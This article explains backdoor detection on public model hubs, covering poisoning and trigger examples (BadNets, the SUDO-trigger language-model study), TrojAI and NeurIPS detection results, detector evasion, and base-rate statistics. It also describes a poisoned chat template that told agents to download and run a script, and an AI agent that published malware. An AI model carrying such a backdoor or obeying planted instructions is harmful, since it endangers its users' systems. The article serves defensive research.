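# Scanning public model hubs for backdoors: base rates, false alarms and the limits of AUC

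## What is a backdoored model, and how is a detector's accuracy described?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in the weights of a machine-learning model (the numbers learned in training) and that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Much of the literature calls a backdoor a trojan, and both terms apply to image classifiers, language models and other neural networks.

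Because normal use does not expose a backdoor, researchers have written detectors, or scanners, which are programs that examine a finished model and score how likely it is to be backdoored. An obvious place to run one is a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download trained models. But the published accuracy figures come largely from collections that researchers built for testing. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that the test team of TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, put trojans in roughly half of its models. On a hub, the backdoored share is probably tiny. Given a few definitions, we can largely calculate whether a detector that does well on a half-and-half collection would raise useful alarms on a hub.

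### Triggers, and why ordinary tests miss them

In the best-known image example, a sticker on a stop sign makes a network classify it as a speed-limit sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find and classify US traffic signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some training images, pasted a small yellow square onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images, the backdoored network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

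In language models the trigger is usually a word or phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a few hundred poisoned documents added to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The trained models continued ordinary prompts normally but produced gibberish when a prompt ended with the trigger. Poisoning with 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In a separate experiment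 with a more dangerous backdoor, the same researchers fine-tuned a Llama model (trained it further on a small dataset) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because it measures accuracy on examples held back from training, and those examples do not contain the trigger. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. An attacker aims for this, since a user who sees poor accuracy will reject the model. IARPA's *TrojAI* page adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that nobody sets it off by accident. A larger test set of the same kind therefore helps very little.

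Guessing the trigger is not much more promising. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and the tester also does not know what misbehaviour to look for. The search is somewhat easier than finding one exact phrase, though. In research released in February 2026, Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some language models a single token of the original phrase is enough.

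Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, which matters on a hub because many people download a model to adapt it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger sticker. In a network adapted from a clean original, the sticker changed accuracy by only 2.5 points.

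### Malicious files are a different problem

Hubs already scan for malicious code, which is a different threat from a backdoor in a model's weights. A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft treats tampering with the code as a familiar malware problem, to be handled with existing malware tools. The malicious code usually comes in a pickle file, long the default format for weights saved with the PyTorch library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order when it loads the file, and some of those instructions can import and call functions. A file presented as model weights can therefore run an attacker's commands on the computer that opens it.

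Hugging Face's hub scans every file with an antivirus program each time a user commits a change, according to the company's *Malware Scanning* page. According to its *Pickle Scanning* page, a second scan checks for pickle exploits, which the antivirus does not cover. It reads the instructions in each pickle file without executing them, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that this second scan is not foolproof. Since October 2025, the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, beside the files.

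None of these scans can detect a backdoor in the weights. The traffic-sign network contains no hostile instructions, only weights that differ somewhat from those honest training would have produced. If it were saved in safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable instructions, it would pass the scans, and in the file-security sense it would be clean. An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, an intermediate case that Reese and colleagues set aside because a recipient can compare the network's definition with the published one. From here on, "backdoor" means a backdoor in the weights, and a clean model is one into which nobody has deliberately put a backdoor. A clean model may still be a bad model, and some of its ordinary mistakes can cause a detector to report a backdoor.

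### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Some detectors use weight analysis, which computes statistics of a model's parameters without running the model. Others use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model show backdoor behaviour. Either way, each model gets a numerical score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models it flags. Medical writers call the TPR sensitivity and one minus the FPR specificity. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more backdoors but also raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called an operating point.

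Suppose a detector has scored ten models, five backdoored and five clean. The table ranks them by score, and each row gives the two rates that result from flagging that model and every model above it.

| Model | Score | Truth | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | backdoored | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | backdoored | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.80 | backdoored | 60% | 0% |
| D | 0.70 | clean | 60% | 20% |
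| E | 0.60 | backdoored | 80% | 20% |
| F | 0.50 | clean | 80% | 40% |
| G | 0.40 | backdoored | 100% | 40% |
| H | 0.30 | clean | 100% | 60% |
| I | 0.20 | clean | 100% | 80% |
| J | 0.10 | clean | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold moves down the table, the curve steps up for each backdoored model and right for each clean one. In this example, it rises to a TPR of 60%, steps right for D, rises to 80%, steps right for F, rises to 100% and then runs along the top.

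The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. The area consists of five columns, one for each clean model. Each column is 0.2 wide, and the heights are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the AUC is 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Five backdoored and five clean models can be paired in 25 ways. A, B and C each outscore all five clean models, E outscores four and G outscores three, so the backdoored model scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, or 0.88. The two methods agree because each column under the curve belongs to one clean model, and the column's height is the share of backdoored models that score above it. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tied pair counting as half. *Resolving power* (2023) credits this property to Green and Swets in 1966 and to Hanley and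 McNeil in 1982. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

If we replace each clean model with 100 identical copies, the collection holds five backdoored models and 500 clean ones. Every step to the right becomes 100 steps, each a hundredth as long, so the curve does not change. The backdoored model scores higher in 2,200 of the 2,500 pairs, and the AUC is still 0.88. But with the threshold at 0.60, the detector used to flag four backdoored models and one clean one, and it now flags the same four backdoored models and 100 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real has dropped from 80% to just under 4%.

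*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) contains the same demonstration on simulated scores. It starts with 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeats the negatives until there are 9,900. The ROC curve stays the same, but there is a fall in average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms over all thresholds.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the ROC curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider the curve deceptive when positives are rare, because readers take high specificity to mean that the alarms are reliable. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, answer that the curve is robust to imbalance and that its critics have misinterpreted it. Richardson and colleagues seem to be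 right about robustness. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, and the ranking in the example did not get worse when more clean models were added. But the AUC doesn't reflect how many clean models there are, which anyone reviewing the alarms needs to know.

### Prevalence and precision

The prevalence, or base rate, is the share *p* of scanned models that are backdoored. Precision, which medical writers call the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged models that are backdoored.

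A formula connects them. Take a collection of *N* models. Of these, *pN* are backdoored, and the detector flags TPR · *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are clean, and it flags FPR · (1 − *p*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels:

precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a test result. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same expression for medical screening, with sensitivity in place of TPR and one minus specificity in place of FPR.

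The formula takes sensitivity and specificity as given. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable properties of a test, but acknowledges that in practice they can shift with the population. This is a serious concern for a detector moved from laboratory-made models to a hub. But prevalence has an effect even if both rates stay constant.

Precision also drops well before positives become rare. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier has a precision of 94.4% on 100 positive and 100 negative cases, or 17 correct alarms for each false one. With 19 times as many negatives and the same score distributions, prevalence is 5% and there are 19 false alarms for every 17 correct ones, so precision falls to 47.2%.

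If a backdoor detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% scans 100 models, 50 of which are backdoored, it flags on average 45 of the backdoored models and 2.5 of the clean ones. Its precision is 45 / 47.5, or about 95%, so a reviewer could treat nearly every alarm as real.

If the same detector, at the same threshold, scans 1,000 models of which one is backdoored, it flags on average 0.9 backdoored models and just under 50 of the 999 clean ones (5%). Precision is 0.9 / 50.85, or about 1.8%.

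Odds make the source of the difference easier to see. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by 18. In the half-and-half collection, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 18 to 1. In the other collection, they start at 1 to 999 and end at 18 to 999, so a flagged model is still much more likely to be clean than backdoored.

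## What did the trojan detection competitions measure, and what scores were reached?

The 90% and 5% rates in that example are invented. Most of the evidence on what real detectors achieve comes from two competitions. TrojAI began in 2020 and produced its last test sets in late 2024. The Trojan Detection Challenge took place in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both tested detectors on collections in which about half the models had backdoors and ranked the detectors by AUC, though TrojAI initially used a different metric.

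### TrojAI and its hidden test sets

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 with procurement in mind. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes an organisation that pays a third party to develop a model, receives the finished weights and has to decide whether to trust them. The programme also considered an attacker who downloads a model from Hugging Face, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. In both cases, the detector takes the finished model and returns an estimated probability that it has a backdoor.

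The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, most of them devoted to a single kind of model, and usually divided each round's models into three sets. The training set was public, so that teams could develop detectors on it. NIST kept the test set on its own servers so that people couldn't inspect the models by hand, because the programme was meant to produce automatic tools. Teams submitted their software as a sealed package, which NIST ran on machines without a network connection. They could submit roughly every 12 hours, so NIST used a third set, also secret, to check whether they had tuned their detectors to the test set over many submissions.

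The test team produced 19,264 models for these rounds. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Test sets ranged from 12 to 504 models. Another 28,235 models were left over because they failed the accuracy criteria or the team had made more than it needed.

The criteria for the test models affect what the scores mean. In the language-model round of April 2024, a backdoored model qualified only if every trigger had an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears) above 95%. The test team also tried to make its models accurate and robust, because detectors kept flagging ordinary misclassification as backdoors. False positives were still a major problem throughout the programme.

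NIST released fewer training models over time to encourage detectors that need few examples. The first round had 1,000. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page, the April 2024 round had two, both backdoored, and NIST referred teams to Hugging Face for examples of clean models.

### From cross-entropy to AUC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by their average cross-entropy loss over the test set, where lower is better. If a detector reports a probability *q* that a model is backdoored, its loss on that model is −ln *q* when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is clean. Always answering 50% gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The pass mark for the first round was half of that, 0.3465, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 71% on every model would just pass.

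This metric penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reporting a probability of 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3 and reporting 0.999 gives 6.9, although most people would read both as the same wrong verdict. In a test set of 100 models, a single mistake at 0.999 uses up a fifth of the permitted loss.

Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and some worked hard at it. In the image-classification round of September 2022, Reese and colleagues found that one team had reduced its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The lower loss came mostly from better-calibrated probabilities, since the team had barely improved at telling trojaned models from clean ones.

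The next round used models that detect malware in PDF files. The submission with the lowest loss, 0.147, reported only two values, 0 and 0.92, and had an AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team used a wider range of values and had the best AUC in the round, 0.992, but a worse loss of 0.244.

We can infer the two-valued submission's probable error rates from its loss and AUC. If half of the 120 test models were backdoored, both scores match those of a detector that gave a probability of 0.92 to all 60 backdoored models and five of the 60 clean ones, for a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 8.3%. Of the 65 alarms, 60 (92%) would be real, so the reported probability was about right for this test set, though it would not be for a hub.

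The programme eventually made AUC its main metric, so that results would reflect how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, not how well it calibrates its probabilities. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models, so a team can't improve its result by shrinking its probabilities towards 0.5.

### How a detector arrives at a score

Weight analysis is ordinary machine learning in which each data point is a neural network. In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed simple statistics for each layer of a model, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, and measures of the weight matrix's overall size and structure. The team then trained a standard classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. The detector computes the same statistics for a new model and uses the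 classifier's output as the score.

Another version works directly on the weights, putting them in one long list. It keeps the 1,000 that best separate the two groups of training models and fits a logistic regression to them. The score is 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the list of selected weights and *w* and *b* are learned from the training models. If all the models started from the same public model, the detector can first subtract that model's weights, leaving only the changes from later training.

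This version works poorly on networks trained from different random starting points, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and the weight in a given position may have a different role in each network. Sorting the weights in each layer by size avoids this problem, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from the 2022 challenge. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one group of TrojAI models that had started from pre-trained networks.

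Weight analysis is usually fast. The ICSI detector scanned all the models in the PDF round in about ten minutes. But weight analysis needs labelled training models similar to the ones it will scan, and it gives a reviewer only a number, with no trigger to test.

Trigger inversion looks for the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the detector adds a patch to some clean images and calculates how small changes to the patch would alter the network's output. It adjusts the patch step by step until the network assigns the images to a chosen class, and it may repeat this for every class. A small patch that works on nearly every image suggests a planted trigger. The size matters because a large enough patch can fool almost any network. The detector can base its score on the patch's size and how often it works, or use a classifier trained on such features.

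Text is harder to search because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. Some methods get around this by searching over weighted mixtures of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing each mixture towards a single token.

For large language models, a team from Purdue University built a detector, BAIT, that searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. If training has taught a model a fixed response, each token of that response makes the next one very likely. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. The score reflects how probable the best continuation is, and the team treated anything above 0.9 as an alarm. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98.

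Inversion can be slow. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds with its detector, ODSCAN, which quickly drops unpromising candidates.

### TrojAI scores, 2020 to 2024

After the first round, NIST took five submissions that had passed on the test set and ran them on 100 holdout models. The best had an AUC of 0.97 and a loss of 0.225. Two of the five would have failed on these models, with losses of about 0.40 and 0.41, although their AUCs were just under 0.90.

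The table shows that result and later scores from Reese and colleagues. The fourth column gives the ICSI detector's scores, and the last gives the best score they report for a different detector in the same round.

| Round | Task of the scanned models | Test models | AUC, ICSI weight statistics | AUC, another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | image classification | 100 (holdout) | – | 0.97 |
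| 12 (Dec 2022) | PDF malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 13 (Feb 2023) | object detection | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 (July 2023) | reinforcement learning | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 (Aug 2023) | question answering | 240 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 (Aug 2023) | reinforcement learning | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 (Nov 2023) | Android malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 (Feb 2024) | malicious network traffic detection | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
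| 19 (Apr 2024) | text generation (Llama 2) | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but they do not rise steadily over time, and the same method can do very well in one round and poorly in another. In round 13, which mixed several architectures and datasets, ODSCAN scored 0.93, the ICSI detector scored 0.75, and the logistic regression on raw weights was close to guessing. In round 18, both detectors in the table ranked a clean model above a backdoored one in more than a quarter of pairs. NIST's *Results* page warns that leaderboard scores describe performance on one dataset, not a detector's general quality.

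The perfect score in round 19 seems the most relevant one for a hub full of language models. Purdue achieved it with BAIT, and the research institute SRI International did so with a detector that searches for memorised sequences. But the test set had only six backdoored and six clean models, so an AUC of 1.00 means that a detector ranked the backdoored model higher in all 36 pairs. The two teams' cross-entropy losses were 0.32 and 0.28, not far below the old pass mark, so their detectors ranked the models perfectly without giving very confident probabilities.

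The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had memorised the phrases. For example, when a prompt ended in "mercury", the model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

In later models, the test team kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger but made the behaviour less rigid, so that the trigger changed the content of the answer. One such model would answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product, often one it had not seen in training. This behaviour should be harder to detect for a method that looks for one memorised sentence. A later round, in October 2024, had 136 instruction-following models in its test set, but the final report's table of trigger-inversion results stops at round 19.

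### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The NeurIPS competition had a larger test set and a track for attackers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, with 1,000 each for training, validation and testing. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or German traffic signs. The trigger was either a patch or a pattern blended into the whole image. To make detection harder, the organisers trained the backdoors into clean networks with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights and behaviour.

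The three best teams had AUCs of 99.98%, 99.96% and 99.5%. Three published detectors used as baselines scored 62.9% to 73.7%. The winning team, Exness, analyzed the networks' weights, and on most of the networks it needed little more than summary statistics for each layer and a simple regression. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page, teams could submit only five sets of predictions for the test networks, which left little room for tuning by trial and error.

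In two other tracks, teams received backdoored networks and had to identify the class that the trigger produced or the location of the trigger patch. In the fourth, each team had to produce 200 backdoored digit classifiers that standard detectors would miss, with triggers that worked more than 97% of the time. The best of these detectors had an AUC of 94.1% against ordinary backdoors, 73.9% against the organisers' own evasive backdoors, and between 49.3% and 54.2% against the three winning entries, which is about as good as guessing.

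Those last figures make the attacks look slightly better than they were. Attackers earned a better score by pushing two of the detectors below 50%, but a detector that is reliably wrong can be made useful by reversing its scores. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they allowed for it, the winning attacks still beat the organisers' own. A third detector did no better than chance, even though the organisers had trained it on the attackers' networks.

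For the final round, the organisers used one of the top three attack methods to make 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them again backdoored. The baseline detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%, while two teams scored 100% and a third 99.7%. New detectors could therefore reliably find backdoors that the existing ones could not. This is encouraging, but it also shows that a detector's AUC depends heavily on whether the attacker has seen the detector or the defender has seen the attack. If a hub used a published detector, attackers could test their models against it before uploading them.

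The 2023 edition does not add to these figures. According to CodaLab (2023), teams knew that a language model contained trojans and had to predict them, so there were no clean models for a detector to flag by mistake.

### The case for half-and-half test sets

Competition organisers have good reasons to use equal numbers of clean and backdoored models when they want to compare detectors, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not matching the mix on a public hub.

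The main reason is training time. Reese and colleagues put it at 5 to 10 hours per model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even for the simpler TrojAI models such as image classifiers. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a test set with 50 backdoored models would need 50,000 models, which would take 250,000 to 500,000 processor-hours to train. A balanced set with 50 backdoored models needs only 100 models and at most 1,000 processor-hours.

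A balanced test set also gives the most information for a fixed number of models. When we compare the scores of *m* backdoored and *n* clean models, the variance of the result is roughly proportional to 1/*m* + 1/*n*. With 200 models, this sum is 0.02 for an even split and about 0.505 for two backdoored and 198 clean models, so the margin of error is about five times as large for the uneven split. The AUC does not depend on the proportions, as the ten-model example showed.

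An unbalanced set of models would also have let a program meet TrojAI's cross-entropy pass mark without examining any of them. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, a program that reported a 0.1% chance of a backdoor for every model would have a loss of about 0.008, far below the pass mark. On a balanced set, a program that ignores the models cannot get a loss below 0.693.

With AUC, the organisers don't have to choose a threshold. A buyer checking one expensive model might accept a false positive rate that would be far too high for a hub, so a competition that fixed the threshold for one would be less useful to the other. Teams can also enter detectors that score models on completely different scales.

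Cost limits the number of clean models in a test less than the number of backdoored ones, because clean models do not all have to be trained for the purpose. In the Llama 2 round, NIST directed teams to Hugging Face for clean examples. A test that combined a few dozen purpose-built backdoored models with thousands of downloaded ones would measure the false positive rate much more precisely. However, nobody could guarantee that all the downloaded models were clean, and a detector might do well just by recognising which models came from the test team.

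AUC also doesn't show how many clean networks a hub would have to flag to catch every backdoor. If the 2022 challenge's 1,000 test networks were evenly split, they formed 250,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, and the winning AUC of 99.98% means that the clean network scored higher in about 50 of those pairs. If all 50 involved the same clean network, a threshold low enough to catch every backdoor would flag only that one, or 0.2% of the clean networks. If all 50 involved the same backdoored network, the AUC would be the same, but catching every backdoor would mean flagging 10% of the clean networks.

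## How many models does a hub hold, and how many might be backdoored?

To turn percentages like these into numbers of alarms, we need to know how many models a hub holds and what share of them have backdoors. The number of models is public, but nobody knows the share, so for now we can only calculate with several assumed values.

### Three million repositories, most of them hardly used

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year analysis, gives a total of 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, or about 2,500 new model repositories a day. AI agents created about one in seven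 of the hub's new repositories in September, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn analysis.

Most of the models are rarely downloaded. In the mid-year analysis, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The other 2.9 million shared the remaining 0.8%. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the top 200 models alone accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

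The 85.6% figure is uncertain, because the spring report put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. Growth cannot explain the difference, because a model's lifetime download count never falls. Even if none of the 530,000 repositories added by the summer had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%. The two analyses presumably counted models or downloads differently. In both, a small minority of models get nearly all the use, which is one reason to consider scanning popular models first.

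Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. Automated systems inflate the counts for small models like this because they may download the same files on every run.

### Copies, fine-tunes and what counts as one model

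Many repositories hold derivatives, which are models made from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with the original model. A quantised copy stores the weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, so it needs less memory. A merged model combines the weights of several models into one.

Qwen, Alibaba's model family, has the most derivatives. According to the mid-year analysis, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen had more than 170,000 by the autumn.

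Most conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers, come from people with no connection to the original developer. The AI Wire reports 28,531 of these conversions, of which Qwen published only 54. Somebody who wants to run Qwen on a laptop may therefore get the weights from a stranger. An attacker could publish a backdoored conversion and reach anyone who chose to download it, without breaking into Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

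The number of a model's derivatives depends on how we count them. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 for Qwen, but over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. The prevalence of backdoors also depends on what we count.

Suppose an attacker uploads one backdoored fine-tune to a hub with 3.27 million repositories, and other users unknowingly publish 32 quantised copies that keep the backdoor. The hub then has 33 backdoored repositories, a prevalence of about 1 in 99,000. If each quantised repository offers the model at eight levels of precision, there are 257 backdoored files, all from a single attack and a single model family. If each repository has 100 downloads, the total is 3,300, or one for every 470,000 downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in those seven months.

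The right unit depends on the question. Someone who wants to know the chance that their next download is backdoored should weight models by downloads, and someone studying how often attackers strike should count families. A hub's operator should count files, because they have to find and remove every bad one. The repository is the most convenient unit for calculating the results of a scan, because the hub's size is known in repositories and a reviewer would probably handle alarms one repository at a time.

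Derivatives need their own scans because they can differ from the original model. A fine-tune can add a backdoor that the original never had, and further training can weaken an inherited one, as it did with the Swedish traffic signs. Even quantisation can be harmful. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built language models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once a user quantised them.

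Repositories also change after people start using them. In an attack that Düzgün describes, someone uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The attacker later edited the accompanying text templates so that the models would output requests for users to run a command that unpacked the program. An attacker could also replace a model's weights after uploading it, so a scan result applies only to the version scanned.

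Finally, 3.27 million is higher than the number of complete models. An adapter's repository may not include the model it modifies, and some repositories contain no weights. A detector could not score these without finding the missing parts.

### Known backdoors on hubs

The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of the open language model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. This was a backdoor only in a loose sense, since an ordinary question about the moon landing triggered the false answer. But it showed that someone could tamper with a model's weights and distribute it under a plausible name.

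Other researchers have uploaded backdoored models openly. For a competition at a machine-learning conference in 2024, a group at ETH Zurich published five backdoored language models on Hugging Face and asked teams to find the triggers. The repository names identified the models as poisoned. Five models in 3.27 million is already about 1 in 650,000, so anyone estimating prevalence has to state whether they include research models like these. The remaining calculations exclude labelled models because a scan is meant to find backdoors that the uploader has not disclosed.

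The malicious uploads that security researchers reported in November 2026 did not have backdoors in their weights. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's messages into the text that the model reads. In one group of models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false system instruction, which told any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To a user, this would look just like a backdoored model, but even a perfect weight-analysis detector would have rated the models clean.

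Hugging Face's scanners can miss poisoned chat templates too. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports uploading several models with such templates and later removing them. It documents one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, that completed the hub's security scan without a warning.

In another case that month, the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama fine-tune whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published it, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day.

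As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of somebody maliciously planting a backdoor in the weights of a model on a hub, though a little-noticed report may exist. Even if there is none, the prevalence could still be above zero. Companies routinely search for malicious code, which is visible to anyone who reads the right part of a file, but those searches miss a backdoor in the weights. Such a backdoor may also have a trigger that nobody has used yet. If somebody did use it, the victim would see the model give one bad answer, which also happens fairly often without an attack.

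The lack of known backdoors puts a useful limit on their prevalence only if someone has searched a large number of models. Suppose a perfect test examined 300,000 randomly chosen models and found no backdoors. If the prevalence were 1 in 100,000, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.00001)^300,000, or about 5%, so we could be fairly confident that the true figure was lower. A test with a TPR of 90% would need about 333,000 models to support the same conclusion, and someone would have to investigate every alarm and show that it was false.

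Most criminals would probably choose to put malicious code in a model file rather than backdoor the model's weights, which suggests that weight backdoors are rare. Malicious code can run as soon as somebody loads the file, and stolen passwords are immediately useful. An attacker who backdoors the weights has to wait for someone to deploy the model, get the trigger into its input and then benefit from its output.

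That may change as more models can run commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. If a coding agent runs on a backdoored model, the attacker can get much the same result as with a malicious file. Planting the backdoor is not especially hard either, since 250 documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

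### Estimating prevalence from a scan

Since we can infer so little from known cases, an obvious alternative is to run a detector on the hub and estimate the number of backdoored models from the number of alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

Let *f* be the flag rate, the share of all scanned models that the detector flags. It is the denominator of the precision formula:

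*f* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR

Solving for the prevalence *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the rate we would expect if every model were clean. The denominator is how much the flag rate would rise if every model were backdoored instead.

This correction works well when backdoors are common. The invented detector from earlier, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, flags 47.5% of a collection in which half the models are backdoored. The correction gives (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.5, the true share. If we had wrongly assumed an FPR of 4.9%, the estimate would barely change, to 50.06%.

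Now suppose the prevalence is 1 in 100,000. The same detector flags 5.00085% of the models. With the correct FPR, the formula still gives exactly 1 in 100,000. The table shows what it gives if we assume a slightly different FPR and keep the TPR at 90%.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated prevalence | Estimated backdoored repositories in 3.27 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | about 1 in 840 | about 3,900 |
| 5.0% (correct) | 1 in 100,000 | 33 |
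| 5.1% | below zero | about −3,800 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point makes the estimate either almost 120 times too high or negative, depending on the direction of the error. In practice, people replace a negative estimate with zero, so a hub with 33 backdoored repositories would appear to have none.

The backdoored models raise the flag rate by only 0.00085 percentage points, so any error in the FPR has to be smaller than that. To measure an FPR of 5% with a standard error of 0.00085 points, we would have to test about 660 million independent models known to be clean, which is 200 times as many as the hub holds. Even if we knew the detector's long-run FPR exactly, the number of false alarms on a hub of this size would typically vary by about 400 by chance, while the backdoored models would add only about 30 flags. The variation would probably be larger in practice, because a detector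 that wrongly flags one model is likely to flag its copies too.

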